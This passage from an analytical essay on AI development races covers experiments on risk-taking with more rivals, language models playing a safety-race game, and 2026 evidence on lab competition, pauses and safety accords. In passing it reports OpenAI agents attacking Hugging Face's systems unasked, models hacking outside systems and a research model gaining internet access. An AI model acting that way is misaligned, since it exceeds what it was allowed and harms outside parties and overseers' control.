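None of those races had more than two players. The clearest evidence on the effect of the number of rivals comes from *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), which used a contest in which taking risks never helps. In each of 15 rounds, 192 Norwegian students each received 100 units and could bet any part of them in a lottery that returned four times the bet with 20 percent probability and nothing otherwise. The student with the most units in each group at the end of the round won a cash prize.

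The best bet is zero, however many rivals there are. With three rivals, a player who bets less than all of them wins if none of their bets pays off. That happens at least 51 percent of the time, while a player's own bet pays off only 20 percent of the time.

| Group | Average bet | Players' bets of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four players who learn the winner's total each round | 50.5 | 20% |

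Going from two players to four doubled the average bet, although it gave nobody a good reason to bet more. Race models can't produce this effect because their players cut safety only when it helps them. If people who run labs also take more risk than they have reason to when competitors are added, the models understate how much an extra competitor adds to the risk.

Bets rose after rounds in which the winner had ended with a high total (last row), which suggests that players copied risky winners. A cautious entrant might set an example of caution instead, but only if it sometimes won and its rivals could see how it had won.

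In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) compared two-player and eight-player contests and varied how strongly better performance improved a player's chance of winning. Players were especially likely to take more risks when they had many rivals and small differences in performance decided the winner. This resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that decisive races are generally more dangerous, and it suggests that extra competitors do the most harm in such races.

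### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so only 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54 percent, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

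A model can match people on average and still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, leaving about an eighth unsorted. People showed all eleven patterns, while GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three and Claude Opus 5's into two. Claude Opus 5 also reacted to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe nearly always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

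Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. In the next table, the figures for races between two companies come from their separate two-player races, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Unsafe choices | Two companies | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

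Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies rose from three to five. GPT-5.4-nano showed a large jump between two and three companies, but the two sets of races weren't matched. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Pham and colleagues therefore don't attribute these differences to the number of rivals.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described the company's head as fond of risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that when a model often chooses Unsafe, its most reckless copies become the leaders, a problem that also complicates the human results.

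Changing such instructions from the most cautious description to the most daring raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. A model may also choose without understanding the race. In a test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time.

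### A player that always chooses Safe

Neither study tested a strictly cautious entrant, because no treatment fixed a player's choice at Safe. The payoffs show how such a player would fare, and the table gives average earnings, in units, for a two-player race. The last column is a new calculation, and the others follow from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe once against always Safe |
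|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 | 102 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 97 |

At the lowest risk level, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so neither has much reason to be careful. At the higher levels, the best reply to a player that always chooses Safe is the tactic from the previous section, skipping safety only once, at the start. The cautious player would therefore make its rival almost as careful as itself.

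People probably wouldn't respond so neatly. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the rival's chance of a setback would be about 28 percent if it chose Unsafe throughout the race at the 47 percent rate seen after a Safe move. Between two ordinary players, the winner's chance of a setback is about 40 percent, because winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Replacing an ordinary player with a cautious one might therefore lower the risk by around 12 percentage points. This rough projection assumes that the other player's last move causes the difference in behaviour, which the experiment can't establish.

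The cautious player could never win outright, because one Unsafe move by its rival puts the rival ahead for good. At best it would tie, which would happen only about 4 percent of the time in a five-round race. The game therefore can't measure how much good a cautious entrant does by winning in place of a riskier competitor.

A better test would use a computer player that always chooses Safe and compare four kinds of race:

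- Two ordinary players.
- Three ordinary players.
- Two ordinary players and the Safe player.
- One ordinary player and the Safe player.

Comparing the first and third kinds of race would show the effect of adding a cautious entrant, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of replacing an ordinary competitor with a cautious one. In some races, the Safe player should join after a few rounds, with a randomly chosen head start that lets it win. Telling only some participants that this player will never choose Unsafe would show whether a believable commitment matters. A setback should cost every player their earnings, whoever caused it, and the main outcome should be how often setbacks happen. In the original experiment, people's shares of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so detecting a 10-point change in that share would take roughly 90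 races of each kind.

Researchers could cheaply run a first version with the language models that Pham and colleagues used. Pham and colleagues had each model play only against copies of itself, so a cautious model such as Claude Sonnet 5 never faced a reckless one such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### How far these players stand in for labs

The participants risked a few pounds in an anonymous game, whereas lab leaders know their rivals, negotiate with them and have reputations to protect. The players in the online race could not talk to each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a cautious entrant would make an agreement easier. It also leaves out the shared disaster that most AI race models depend on. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures harm other companies or the public.

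Experience might make labs less prone to pointless risks than students. In Eriksen and Kvaløy's most competitive contests, under 10 percent of players bet nothing in the early rounds, but just over 30 percent did so by the last round. The rest tended to bet more as the contest went on, so practice didn't help everyone. Labs also make decisions through boards and teams, which might catch an individual's mistakes or reward the people keenest to win.

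Language models are a weaker substitute for a lab's leaders, because a sentence about the risk attitude of the executive they are playing can change their choices more than any feature of the race. A researcher using them to predict labs' behavior would first have to decide how cautious each lab's leaders are, which is much of what the researcher wanted to find out.

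## How the observed industry compares with the models

The race models differ in how many firms they assume (some have two, others five), whether rivals can see everything, and whether the winner takes the whole prize. Evidence from 2026 on real labs' positions and behavior fits some of these assumptions better than others.

### How many labs, and how close together

The number of labs in the race depends on which companies are counted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes Anthropic as competing mainly with OpenAI. Google also has models near the top, which makes three. In September 2026, five AI developers signed a White House safety accord: these three, Meta and xAI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework for managing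 frontier AI risks in 2025.

In the 2013 model with public information and e = µ = 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk by about as much as going from five to twelve. Which labs to count depends on the model. In the 2013 model, a lab matters only if it is close enough to threaten the leader, but in one version of Gan's simulation every frontier system adds its own danger, so a lab in fifth place counts too.

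Most estimates of the gap in months cover models whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer gap for cybersecurity, so the gap varies by skill. The gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are harder to estimate in months because all three keep stronger models in-house than they release.

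Even so, a three-month gap is short enough to cause trouble for an agreement among the leading American labs. If those labs slowed to half speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, a rival three months behind would catch up in six months, and the agreement would then have to include that rival or end.

The order of the labs has also changed. OpenAI had a head start of about five years on Anthropic, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) said in September that Anthropic was winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". This fits the patent-race models in which a follower can overtake the leader. It is harder to reconcile with those in which a small head start makes everyone else give up. It also means that a cautious entrant won't necessarily stay behind.

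### What labs know about each other's unreleased systems

Rivals can test each other's products as soon as they come out, but not each other's unreleased systems. The real industry therefore falls between the private-information and public-information cases of the 2013 model, and Fudenberg and Koh's version with a deployment lag describes it better than either case.

Labs exchange some information. Six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the agreement works. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law may deter deeper cooperation even where the law would allow it.

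A newer source of information about rivals is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with the access of an employee. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that they have begun work. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, let rivals learn within weeks how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They did not learn how Anthropic was improving them, because it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

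That is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend, since a rival needs to know a lab's speed, but not its methods, to respond to it. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which suggests that rivals can't rely on what a lab discloses about itself. The White House accord does less to inform rivals because, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out, it provides for outside audits but doesn't require companies to publish the results.

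### What the leader gains and where the resources come from

Race models need a prize for finishing first, which nobody has observed yet because no lab has finished. Company valuations are the nearest substitute. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funds in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

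These valuations are bets on a race still under way, so their closeness is only weak evidence that second place is worth nearly as much as first. If the winner of a two-lab race took everything, the same valuations would mean only that investors gave Anthropic a 56 percent chance of winning and OpenAI 44 percent. Stronger evidence against a pure winner-takes-all race is that both companies already earn billions from intermediate models. That fits Gan's assumption that every surviving lab keeps a business and one of them also wins a prize, but it doesn't support any particular size for the prize.

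On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model. In Gan's baseline, a six-week delay lowers a racing lab's expected payoff by about 4 percent, before counting any gain in safety. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially since the company announced several things at once and its shares had been below their offer price only the week before.

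Anthropic brought mostly new money into the industry, but most of its people already worked in the field. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026, far more than employees leaving OpenAI could have taken with them. Skilled researchers are scarcer than money. Felstead cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one specialist from Apple, and Amodei describes recruiting people who had turned down offers from rival labs. In the worked example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious firm brought AGI forward or delayed it depending on whether its resources were new or taken from rivals. Anthropic has both, but if computing power limits progress more than talent does, it is closer to an entrant with new resources, which brings AGI forward.

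Anthropic also rents data-centre capacity from Elon Musk's company, which builds competing models (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk therefore earns something when Anthropic grows, so an enmity of 1, the value in many of the worked examples, is too high for these two rivals if they care only about money.

### Which safety practices spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI issued a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies with such frameworks by 2025.

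The spread of safety frameworks looks like the copying in the evolutionary models, in which neighbours can copy a well-connected safe developer. Amodei describes one way this might happen. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, and governments were also pressing for safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, so many of the later frameworks may owe more to that promise than to Anthropic's example.

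Companies also copied the exceptions. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The more permissive October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's extra contribution to the danger would be small. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not.

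The 2024 exception follows the logic of Polborn's model, in which the most reckless player alone determines the danger, so extra care by anyone else doesn't reduce it. The exception is hard to reconcile with Gan's model, in which each lab adds to the total hazard, so a second careless lab increases it.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks than whether they have them. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI did not fully follow the framework it had adopted. The evolutionary models can't represent a firm that copies a framework without the conduct it calls for, because they treat a developer's strategy as its conduct.

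None of the models has a player that lobbies, as real labs do. A lab that gets its own practices written into law affects rivals that would never have copied them. Anthropic supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency from frontier developers, and Amodei has since called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety.

### Calls to slow down, and what happened to speed

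In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow capabilities progress so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to.

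His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, government-supported limits on speed agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two depended on others. This pattern is what one would expect under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy from a leader that thinks its rivals might follow but won't rely on it.

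Berkowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, and cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back the development of tools for pacing. Altman's promise is the clearest case of a rival matching a cautious lab's move within hours. But admitting evaluators slows a lab only slightly, and merely agreeing that everyone should slow down has no effect on its speed.

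The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, though its text allows for the steps to become law later. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

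In the 2013 model, every precaution slows a team down, so a promise to take more care is also a promise to go slower. The accord does not fit that assumption well. Six rivals could sign it in one afternoon partly because it committed them to more care without committing them to go slower. Gan's model also treats care and speed separately, and in that model the accord does not change the speed of the race.

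In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, and it paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The models disagree about how rivals should respond to a pause. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals ease off. In Fudenberg and Koh's, rivals that are ahead have less reason to wait, and in Gan's baseline, rivals ignore a small delay. Public evidence doesn't show which model was right, because an 11-day pause is too short to show up in any developer's measured progress. The pause also required little sacrifice, as OpenAI still held its annual developer event on 29 September, in the middle of the pause, and launched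 a range of new products there.

METR, whose assessment covers a longer period, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's appeal. The contrast is fair as a description of the company, but the acceleration was already one of the reasons he gave for the appeal, so it can't show that the appeal failed.

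The finding fits poorly with models in which speed is purely a choice, because a lab that never changed how it divides its resources would still have sped up. The speedup also makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With the parameters used earlier, pacing becomes possible once the hazard reaches 0.5. If full speed doubles while safety research advances no faster, this cutoff rises to 1.5, because a firm that holds back now gives up three times as much growth. If safety research doubles its speed as well, the cutoff rises to 1. In both cases, a hazard of 0.9, which used to allow either racing or pacing, allows only racing. Pacing remains possible only if the hazard has risen about as fast as the growth a firm gives up by holding back, which is roughly what Amodei argues.

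At the end of November, Amodei announced limits on Anthropic that didn't depend on anyone else. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh adds that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

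Häggström finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, so six waits would add up to 84 days. In Gan's three-lab calibration, delaying one lab by 84 days lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to about 73 percent. Six waits of 60 days, binding on every lab, would add up to about a year, and the best common rule with a year's delay lowers the chance to 47 percent. Both figures overstate the benefit of waiting, since a lab can keep using its older models for research in the meantime. They support Häggström's complaint that 14 days is too short and Amodei's case for making the waiting period law.

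### Two readings of the record

Anthropic's defenders can point out that OpenAI and Google were already building frontier models in 2021, and that Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would probably have joined them anyway. Anthropic, now the leader by Karpf's account, has let outsiders measure its speed and publish an embarrassing answer, delayed its own training and asked for laws that would bind it. Its largest rival matched the promise on evaluators within a day, and all the main American developers then signed an accord that included a form of outside audit. A researcher or campaigner could have asked for the same measures, but could not have offered to adopt them first. Amodei argues that the leading company has the most power to raise the others' standards. If so, a lab that had stayed small and uncompromised would have achieved less.

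Critics can point to the same lead, because Anthropic was founded to make the race safer and now sets its pace. Its models are improving twice as fast as they were a year or so ago, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". On this reading, each promise lasted only until keeping it became a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause alone when rivals pressed ahead, and replaced it with a two-week wait. The practices that spread were those that barely slowed development, and the accord left out the one thing Amodei had said was necessary. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't think the company winning the race should decide how to slow it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further, saying that the September essay made the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

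Much of this dispute is about motives, but the models' results don't depend on them. In Gan's simulation, a limit that binds every lab lowers the risk whether its sponsor is sincere or just wants to stay ahead. The relevant disagreement between the two readings is over who would be leading now, and how fast they would be moving, if Anthropic had never existed.

### Why the record can't settle it

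Amodei says Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. He thinks the company's track record validates this strategy, but there is no record of such a world to compare it with.

Researchers usually handle such a problem with a comparison group, such as a similar industry that had no cautious entrant, but no such group exists. Every other frontier lab competes with Anthropic for customers and staff and can read its research, so none has been free of its influence. OpenAI and xAI also entered as correctives to labs their founders distrusted, but the three cases are not independent, because the companies are in the same race and each was partly a reaction to earlier labs.

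Timing makes it even harder to tell how Anthropic's entry affected risk. Anthropic began in 2021, and OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a rush of investment at the end of 2022. Speed, spending and the number of labs all rose afterwards, which could have happened whether or not Anthropic contributed. Cause may also run the other way. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was taking too little care, so cautious entrants may appear just when a race is becoming more reckless. Cautious entry and greater recklessness would then occur together even if entry had no effect on risk.

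The effect of an extra competitor could also be large but undetectable. In Gan's simulation, when each lab has its own hazard, a third lab adds 19 percentage points to the risk, but by Gan's formula for arrival dates it shortens the takeoff period only from about 20 months to 18. Nobody could detect a two-month difference in the history of an industry whose computing power has been quadrupling every year.

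Rivals' response to one act of restraint by a lab already in the race is easier to measure than the effect of that lab's entry. Anthropic's training delay has a known start and a planned end in January 2027. If embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Google recorded in advance when each company meant to start its next large training run, anyone could later check whether those dates moved.
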